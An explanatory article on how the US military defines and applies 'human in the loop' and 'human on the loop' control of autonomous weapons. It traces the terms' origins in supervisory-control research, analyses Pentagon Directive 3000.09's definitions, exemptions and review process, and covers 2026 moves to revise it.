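# Human in the Loop and Human on the Loop: How the United States Military Defines and Practises Control of AI and Autonomous Weapons

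## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe two ways of dividing the decision to fire a weapon between a person and a machine. A weapon has a human in the loop when it may not engage a target until a person acts to approve it, such as by pressing a key. It has a human on the loop when it may engage by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. Military writers also describe a human as out of the loop when the weapon engages by itself and no person can stop it in time. The loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which American officers often call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

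The phrases apply to very different equipment. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, on a ship in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under human supervision when an attack leaves too little time for a person to respond. Predator and Reaper crews, by contrast, fly their drones from a ground station and decide on each strike themselves.

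The vocabulary reached the general news in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Commentators afterwards complained, for example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, that different groups use the same terms to mean different things.

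### The steps of an engagement

An engagement runs from the first sign of a possible target to the assessment of what the shot did. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) abbreviates this sequence as F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. When discussing human control, it helps to separate choosing a target from approving the attack, which gives a slightly different list: detect, identify, select, approve, fire and assess.

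Suppose a rocket is flying towards a military base. A radar detects a moving object. Software compares its speed and path with those of known threats, identifies it as a rocket, and selects it from among several tracks because it will land inside the base. If a human is in the loop, the sequence stops here. The operator sees the marked track and a request for approval on a screen, and the gun does not fire until the operator approves. After it fires, the radar and the operator assess whether the rocket is still coming.

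If a human is on the loop, the radar and software do the same work up to selecting the target, but the system then fires without anyone approving the shot at this rocket. The operator watches the same track on the same kind of screen, but has a control that stops the gun and must use it before the gun fires or between bursts. If the human is out of the loop, either no such control exists or nobody could reach it in time.

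Machines do much of this work in all three arrangements. Scharre and Horowitz list other tasks that existing weapons perform by themselves, including cueing and prioritising targets, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. A homing missile steers itself through the last part of its flight, but few people would deny that the officer who launched it at a particular ship made the decision to attack. The loop terms matter most for the decision to attack a particular target.

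### What happens if the operator does nothing

The difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained this distinction to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) describes a machine with a human in the loop as one that performs some action, then stops and waits for a person to act before it continues. A machine with a human on the loop does not wait, but a person can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene.

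| Arrangement | Who initiates the shot | If the operator is silent | If the link to the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person, by approving it | The weapon does not fire | No approval can arrive, so the weapon starts no new engagement |
| Human on the loop | The system, while a person monitors it | The weapon fires | No veto can arrive, so the weapon can still fire unless its designers made it hold fire |
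| Human out of the loop | The system | The weapon fires | Nothing changes |

If the operator does not respond, a weapon under in-the-loop control does not attack, while one under on-the-loop control goes ahead. The operator may agree with the machine, have missed the alert, be busy with another one, or be dead. The weapon receives no input in any of these cases, so it responds to all of them in the same way.

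Either default can lead to deaths. Human Rights Watch described Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, as a system that sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. If the operator froze, the rocket would land. A supervised system would intercept the rocket even if the operator froze, but it would also fire at any friendly aircraft that the software had misidentified as a missile. Militaries that run supervised defences have accepted that risk because, as CNAS told the diplomats, the volume and speed of short-warning attacks would overwhelm human operators.

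The column on link failure matters most for uncrewed vehicles. An on-the-loop weapon that loses its link becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon until the link is restored, unless somebody has programmed it to hold fire. The crews of ship and base defences work close enough to the system to disable it physically if a command to cease fire fails, but a drone has no crew aboard to do this.

In-the-loop control also needs a communications link, but a slow one is enough. CNAS estimated that a person could authorise a newly found target over a connection about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem. With no connection, an uncrewed vehicle can still strike fixed targets that a person approved before launch, much as a cruise missile does, but it cannot get permission to strike anything it finds on the way. An armed force that wants to hunt moving targets under heavy jamming therefore has a reason to take the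 person out of the loop. CNAS listed this among the likely motives for building autonomous weapons, along with speed and the fear that other countries will build them.

Time to intervene is the number of seconds between when a person can first understand what the system is about to do and when they can last change it. The writer Peter W. Singer gave half a second as the time for overriding the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), a version of the Phalanx that the US Army used to protect bases in Iraq.

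Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It can affect people who approve a machine's actions as well as people who supervise them. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from ICRAC, a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots, cites an experiment with a control screen for Tomahawk missiles. Operators in the experiment had to approve a computer's recommendations, and they became markedly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong.

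### Where the terms came from

Engineers developed the idea behind "on the loop" for undersea work before the phrase existed. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate in the 1970s, and remotely operated vehicles could keep people out of the water. But steering a mechanical arm by hand through murky water was slow and clumsy, and no computer of the time could do the whole job alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined a compromise called supervisory control, in which a computer runs the task for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprogrammes it or takes over.

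An experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same years illustrates the method. The operator taught the arm to take a nut off a bolt by recording a sequence of positions and commands, then pressed a button to run it. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, a role now called "on the loop".

Sheridan and Verplank also set out ten levels of automation to describe a designer's options. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the machine does the entire task without help. "In the loop" corresponds to level 5 and "on the loop" to level 6. In the condensed table that later writers usually reprint, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.

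The roboticist Noel Sharkey later adapted this kind of scale to weapons. The ladder in Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, has five rungs:

1. A human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a human has a restricted time to veto.
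5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 all count as "in the loop" under the silence test, since nothing happens until a person acts, but they differ greatly in how much the person has thought about the target. Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal. ICRAC rejects level 3 as well as level 4, arguing that a person who merely approves a machine's choice comes to trust it and stops looking for contradictory information. On that view, a human in the loop may offer little more protection than a human on the loop. The objection is serious for planned strikes, where commanders could allow more time for deliberation. It is harder to apply to defence against a rocket seconds away from a base, because the deliberation level 1 requires would take too long to stop it.

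The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which an operator is responsible for the whole system but has almost nothing to do. A later account from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's role into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming happen before the system runs, so people exercise much of their judgment over an on-the-loop weapon hours or months before it fires, when they decide what the software should count as a threat. Singer made the same point about C-RAM, writing that the human takes part mainly through the initial programming and has only a veto once the machine is running.

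A single scale of automation levels proved too simple. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, allowed a system to have a different level at each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A targeting program might gather and sort images almost unaided while a person still makes all the decisions. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than just taking tasks away from them. Sheridan said he was surprised by how seriously others had taken the published levels. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels in 2012. Scharre and Horowitz explain that it did so because different writers' scales rarely matched.

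By then the US Air Force had made supervisory control, or "man on the loop", a planning assumption for its drones. The service's civilian secretary and its chief of staff both signed the flight plan, dated May 2009. The Air Force expected that by 2047 computers could observe, orient, decide and act in microseconds or nanoseconds. People would increasingly move from being in the loop to being on it, where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Under the plan, machines would make lethal decisions only if political and military leaders first settled the legal and ethical questions. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. People would be able to instantly override the system or change its level of autonomy.

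Those last two expectations, decisions in nanoseconds and a human override, are hard to reconcile because nobody can veto a choice that a machine makes and carries out in a nanosecond. A supervisor could stop the next shot, or put the system into a more restricted mode before the fight began, but could not judge a shot in progress. The Air Force replaced the plan in February 2014 with *RPA Vector*, a new outline for remotely piloted aircraft, but the phrase "on the loop" stayed in use.

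*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, defined in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do so without any human input or interaction. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its own policy on autonomy in weapons, which uses different terms. "In the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" roughly matches its supervised one. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" includes supervised weapons, so a weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous in official language.

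Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was formally on the loop but supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of it. It classed C-RAM and similar defences as "automatic", even though C-RAM allows only half a second for a veto, because they carry out pre-programmed operations in a structured setting. For Scharre and Horowitz, however, a machine's complexity has no bearing on whether a person can stop it. They give the example of a land mine, a very simple device with nobody in the loop once someone has armed it.

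### Why one weapon can carry both labels

Most arguments about whether a given weapon is "in" or "on" the loop come from leaving out what the person controls. Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car may steer and brake by itself while its passenger chooses the destination. Control of drones can be divided in the same way. *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Colonel Brandon Baker, the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted to put the pilot "on the loop" over a fleet of small drones that would largely operate by themselves. A human would still decide on airstrikes. This fleet would have a human on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing, so an official who used only one of the phrases could easily mislead a listener.

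The label can also depend on which mode a weapon is in. In 2010, South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots for testing along its border with North Korea. They detected people with heat and motion sensors and sent a warning to a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher. The sentry could not fire without a human command, yet an engineering journal reported that it had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. An outsider could not tell from the hardware which mode was in use.

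People may also describe the same system differently. Anduril, an American defence company, marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. Accounts of C-RAM also differ. An Army publication described a human operator who certifies the target, while Singer described an operator with only a veto. Certifying a target in a fraction of a second may differ little from a veto in practice, but if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire under the first account and fires under the second.

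The result also depends on when one applies the test. If the pilot does nothing before launch, there is no attack, but once launched, the missile continues to its target without further action from the pilot, who could not stop a "fire and forget" weapon anyway. CNAS still counts ordinary homing missiles as weapons under human control, because a person launches them at a specific target and because their seekers have a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter and search. That argument weakens as missiles gain range and searching ability. *A human touch* (2016), a chapter on the Pentagon's directive in a book of legal essays, gives the example of an American anti-ship missile that can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The United States calls that missile semi-autonomous, but the chapter describes the line between semi-autonomous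 and autonomous weapons as increasingly "a distinction without a difference".

The underlying question in the missile dispute is how much a single approval may cover. It may cover one ship that an officer has seen on a screen, or a group of targets, since the Pentagon's rules allow an operator to select a particular formation of tanks as a whole. It may also cover an area and a type of target. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, so the person who launches it need not know which radar it will hit. A person gives approval in all of these cases, but the wider the approval, the more of the target selection the machine does.

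Just Security describes a borderline case. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person selected the formation, but the drones would now have to search the area and identify, without human help, which tanks had belonged to it. The Pentagon's definitions leave open whether the original approval still covers those tanks.

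## Directive 3000.09: the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons

The wording of Directive 3000.09 determines whether the brigade's approval still covers the scattered tanks. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first edition in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a later edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

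The directive governs how the armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they contain AI. It is an internal policy rather than a law, so it binds only Pentagon organisations, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The directive does not cover mines, although an armed mine has nobody in the loop. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion probably covers many decision-support systems (software that finds or recommends targets but does not release a weapon), even if they influence every strike in a campaign.

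### What the definitions cover

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Target selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. By this definition, a missile that steers itself into a ship is not autonomous if an officer chose the ship, but a gun that chooses which incoming rocket to shoot is autonomous even if an operator is watching.

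An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement. This is the closest official term to "human on the loop", though not an exact match. Operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be later than the first shot. The directive does not quantify unacceptable damage or set a minimum time for operators to intervene, so a gun that fires a burst at the wrong object before anyone can stop it might still qualify.

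The directive has no separate term for a weapon with the human out of the loop, meaning one that nobody can override. Such a weapon falls under the general definition of an autonomous weapon system.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in. This category roughly corresponds to human in the loop. The weapon does not fire unless the operator selects a target, but after that it may fire without further input from the operator.

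The directive has a special rule for homing missiles that find their target only after launch. The missile's seeker switches on in flight and searches a limited area of land, sea or sky called the acquisition basket. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on. This is easy when the target is a lone warship in open water and much harder in a crowded strait, so the classification depends on tactics as well as the missile's design.

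A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. A type of target does not count, so an operator may select "the tank company on that road" but not "any tank of that model". The Harpy drone, which searches an area for enemy radars, would therefore be autonomous under the American definitions if nobody had selected the particular radars it would hit.

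| Term in the directive | Who selects the target | Closest loop term | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon, while an operator can end the engagement | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous weapon system without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

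The directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. South Korea's sentry robot, which normally waited for a soldier's command but reportedly also had an automatic mode, would have counted as autonomous under this rule even if nobody ever used that mode.

### The standard of human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a paper for United Nations talks in August 2018, the US government called it a flexible term, because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. According to the paper, people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

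The directive never requires a human in the loop. The phrase appears in neither its policy nor its definitions, and the criteria that senior officials apply when they review a weapon do not include human approval of each engagement. An implied requirement would make little sense, because it would forbid the weapons that the review exists to consider.

The directive comes closest to requiring a weapon to consult a person in its rule on the limits of an engagement. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A weapon that stays within those limits never has to get that input, however many targets it selects.

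Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the directive's. In June 2026 one of them told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may accurately describe what commanders do today, depending on which decisions count as critical. But a commander who used an approved autonomous weapon without a human in the loop would not break the directive.

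The directive sets firmer requirements for the operator's equipment and training. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. None of these requirements sets a pass mark, such as the share of bad recommendations that a trained operator must catch.

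The gap affects semi-autonomous weapons too. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. A weapon can meet the definition of semi-autonomous in all these cases, because the definition depends on who selected the target, not on how well they selected it.

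### How the senior review works

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs two rounds of approval from senior officials, in addition to the ordinary procedures for buying weapons:

1. **Classification.** Officials determine whether the weapon is exempt and should document an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. The armed service concerned can ask a working group of Pentagon policy, legal, testing and military staff for advice.
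2. **Approval before formal development.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.
3. **Approval before fielding.** The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
4. **Review of later changes.** A new review is necessary if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon.

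Before development, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon can keep its engagements within the intended time and area, and that the armed forces' plans for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the safety and cybersecurity features, the plans for testing and for meeting the Pentagon's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

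Before a weapon can be fielded, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogramme it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. Monitoring must be in place to detect changes in data, environment or use that could lead to failures, and lawyers must have completed a full review.

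A service can build and try out an early version of an autonomous weapon without senior approval, because the first review is required only before formal development. That stage begins at a budget and design decision called Milestone B for major weapons, and after the preliminary design review for others. The second review is required before fielding, which includes any operational use, so a service cannot avoid it by calling the weapon a prototype.

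In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require anyone to announce it. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the criteria attached to them. The service must still test the weapon, carry out a legal review and design for appropriate human judgment, but three senior officials would no longer have to check that it has done so before troops use the weapon.

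### Weapons that need no senior review

Four categories are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which the armed forces intend them to operate autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
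- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets only.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, such as jamming an enemy radar.

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers defence against time-critical and saturation attacks, where waiting for an operator's approval could mean losing a ship. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to authorise each shot, and a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than people can handle one by one. The exemption applies only to defence against an incoming attack, so it does not cover a weapon that searches for enemies.

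The restriction to materiel bars a supervised gun from selecting soldiers as targets without senior review, but it still allows the gun to select an aircraft with a pilot inside, because the aircraft counts as materiel. A gun that misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile has therefore selected a permitted kind of target.

The conditions for protecting uncrewed vehicles are looser. A weapon that defends a robotic boat must have an operator supervising it, but the exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. The usual argument for letting a machine fire first is that people will die if it waits, and that argument is weaker when nobody is aboard.

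The fourth category does not require supervision, so a jammer could operate with the human out of the loop and never be reviewed by the senior officials.

Weapons in these categories are exempt from the review. The three officials can still approve an autonomous weapon outside them, such as one meant to attack people or to hunt vehicles behind enemy lines. The directive requires the heads of the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

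### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon announced in January 2023 that the core of the directive was unchanged. The announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Much of the new edition fits that description, but some edits affect how much a machine may do.

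- **"Human" dropped out of the definitions.** The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in the week after its release, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition refers to "an operator", and "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised". The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the edit has little legal effect.
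- **Target selection became a matter of identification.** In 2012 the term meant determining that a target was to be engaged. It now means identifying a target for engagement, which reads less like a decision.
- **The defensive exemptions grew.** The 2012 edition exempted supervised defence of crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 edition added the protection of uncrewed vehicles and allowed networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects.
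- **Engagements acquired a geographic limit.** The 2012 edition required weapons to complete engagements within the intended time. The current one also requires them to stay within the intended area.
- **The approvers changed.** The Pentagon had split its office for acquisition and technology in two, so one under secretary now signs before development and another before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman.
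- **AI received its own rules.** Weapons that use AI must follow the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, including the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. They must also go through tests of whether their software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data.
- **An explicit rule on lost links appears to have gone.** The 2012 edition required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 edition deals with the problem through its general provisions on failures, which include degraded communications and jamming.

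The current edition also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. The Pentagon therefore accepts that some approved weapons will occasionally hit things that nobody meant to attack.

### Testing the boundary: the scattered formation

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), written for Just Security, describes a drone swarm whose target, a formation of enemy tanks, scatters off the road. The case shows where the directive's definitions become unclear. There is little doubt at the moment of selection, because the directive lists a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. If the tanks had stayed on the road, the swarm could have divided them among its drones, chosen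 the order of attack and homed in, and still counted as a semi-autonomous weapon.

One could argue that the group is still the same set of vehicles after the tanks scatter. The operator selected the tanks, not the stretch of road they were on, and the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track and identify its targets. This argument works well if another aircraft has followed each tank since launch and passes its position to the drones, because the swarm would then be attacking exactly the vehicles that a person picked.

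It works badly if nobody has followed the tanks since they were sighted. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in the twenty minutes between the sighting and the launch, so the tanks could be anywhere within an area of more than 300 square kilometres. That area may also contain tanks from another unit, wrecks and civilian vehicles. A drone that recognises the model of tank but cannot tell which ones came from the formation is attacking a type of target, which the glossary expressly excludes from the term "specific target group". Because the drone now selects the targets, it is in substance an autonomous weapon.

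If the brigade approved an attack on one stretch of road within half an hour and the swarm finds the road empty, the rule on time and area requires the swarm to end the engagement or obtain new input. An operator with a working radio link could look at the drones' pictures and select the tanks again, which would put the human back in the loop. If there were no link, the drones would have to give up the attack.

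But the brigade could also have approved a much larger area and a longer time from the start. A swarm searching 300 square kilometres would then stay within its commander's intentions, so the rule would not stop it. The remaining safeguard is how the swarm is classified. If the designers gave it a search function because they expected formations to scatter, the armed forces intend it to select targets, and it should have gone through the senior review. Whether it needed that review therefore depends on what people intended months before the battle, which outsiders can rarely check.

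### A demanding review or a weak safeguard?

Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives requests for senior review, when the current edition came out. He told reporters that the update was meant in part to clarify the directive's language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would share an understanding of it, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Horowitz has since argued publicly that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official who moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, read the 2012 edition the same way.

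Both still consider the directive a serious constraint. A new autonomous weapon needs six approvals from four of the most senior officials in the Pentagon, in addition to everything an ordinary weapon needs. Its sponsors have to explain how it will fail, how an enemy might deceive it and how the operator will understand it. A rule that a person must approve every shot would be simpler, but it would forbid defences that navies have relied on for decades, and it would add little control where the person had no time to think.

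When Human Rights Watch reviewed the first edition of the directive in 2013, it welcomed what it regarded as a de facto moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. But it objected that officials could lift the moratorium through the review or the waiver, and that the standard of appropriate human judgment was too vague to guarantee anything. Like other campaigners, it prefers a standard of meaningful human control, written into a treaty that a later administration could not simply edit.

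Defenders of the directive can fairly argue for a flexible standard because no single level of control fits both a ship's gun and a planned air strike. But that does not rule out setting different levels for different weapons, such as a minimum time to intervene for supervised defences. The review criteria do not set these levels. The criterion on human judgment repeats the directive's undefined phrase, and the criteria are much more specific about reliability, testing and security than about the person's share of the decision. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition either, so adopting that phrase instead would not settle the scattered-formation case.

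Human Rights Watch is right that the waiver leaves a loophole, but it is a limited one because the duties on legal review, testing and design still apply. Even so, the urgent need that justifies a waiver is most likely to arise in a war, when a service is also most likely to want an untried weapon, and the deputy secretary who grants the waiver reports to a secretary who wants to win that war.

It is hard to tell how demanding the review is in practice. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. Perhaps the prospect of review led programme managers to keep a person selecting the targets, in which case the directive was shaping weapons without any formal decision. A more worrying possibility is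 that officials may have placed borderline weapons in the exempt categories. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) described the Pentagon as still largely unforthcoming about which weapons the policy had affected.

The evidence is better on the AI principles that the directive incorporates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three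 of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most were following the guidelines at least in part. The GAO did not examine whether any needed a senior review. Even so, the directive requires a monitoring regime before a reviewed autonomous weapon can be fielded, and officials who do not know whether monitoring will happen would struggle to guarantee it.

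In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026), Human Rights Watch shifted its attention from the directive's wording to the people applying it. It took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on military use as a sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Pentagon could refuse a supplier's conditions and still follow its own rules, so the dispute does not prove that it planned to bypass its review. But a safeguard that consists of senior officials' approval depends on how strict those officials are, and the directive gives nobody outside the department a say.

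### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue it and required a review of the directive every year after that. The memorandum does not specify any new definition. The update must account for the rapidly changing capabilities of AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers.

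The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop, who can monitor a weapon and correct it afterwards without approving anything in advance. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors pay too little regard to it. A new directive could keep the standard of appropriate human judgment without contradicting the order, but the order does not require the Pentagon to keep it.

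A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new edition sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He treats the directive as protection for troops as well as civilians, since a weapon that selects the wrong target may attack friendly forces.

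CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the linked sensors, software and weapons that carry an attack from detection to strike, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover targeting software that the current definitions can miss. Deciding what to review would be difficult, however, because the parts of a kill chain change constantly and a software update to one might alter how the others behave. At the September hearing that Military Times covered, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

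The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. On 16 September, Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's rule, and no new edition appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 definitions are therefore the latest available to the public.

The Pentagon has also been speeding up approvals in other ways. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. The order does not amend Directive 3000.09, but many supervised counter-drone weapons would fall within the directive's exemption for defending bases. Legal review is one of the few checks left on exempt weapons, so shortening it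 matters more for them than for weapons that senior officials also review.

Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for the command's initial operations. Its planners intend to talk to Congress about giving it authorities like those of an armed service, including the power to buy equipment. Under the 2023 directive, the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must test autonomous weapons and submit them for senior review, while combatant commands must use them as approved. A command that both bought and used such weapons would need both sets of duties. The directive does not yet list the new command among the organisations that must submit weapons for review.

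## Joint and service doctrine: from people who initiate to people who monitor

A command for autonomous warfare would need doctrine as well as weapons. Directive 3000.09 is policy, which determines what the armed forces may build and field and who must approve it. Doctrine is the armed forces' written guidance on how to fight. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publishes the doctrine that applies to every service, and each service adds its own. Commanders must follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

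For an automatic gun that defends a base, the directive determines whether the Army needs a senior review before fielding it. Doctrine covers what happens afterwards, such as who at the base may switch the gun to automatic, what that officer should first know about friendly aircraft, and who orders it back to manual. Switching modes can move the human from in the loop to on the loop, or back, without any change in policy.

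The loop terms suit doctrine better than policy because doctrine describes people's work, while the directive sorts weapons into categories. *The End of the Loop*, an Army lawyer's argument for meaningful human control, describes "the loop" as generally representing a decision-making process (DiNapoli, 2026). A headquarters that chooses targets runs such a process even if it contains no weapons. Doctrine therefore covers the software that finds and ranks targets, and much of that software probably falls outside the directive.

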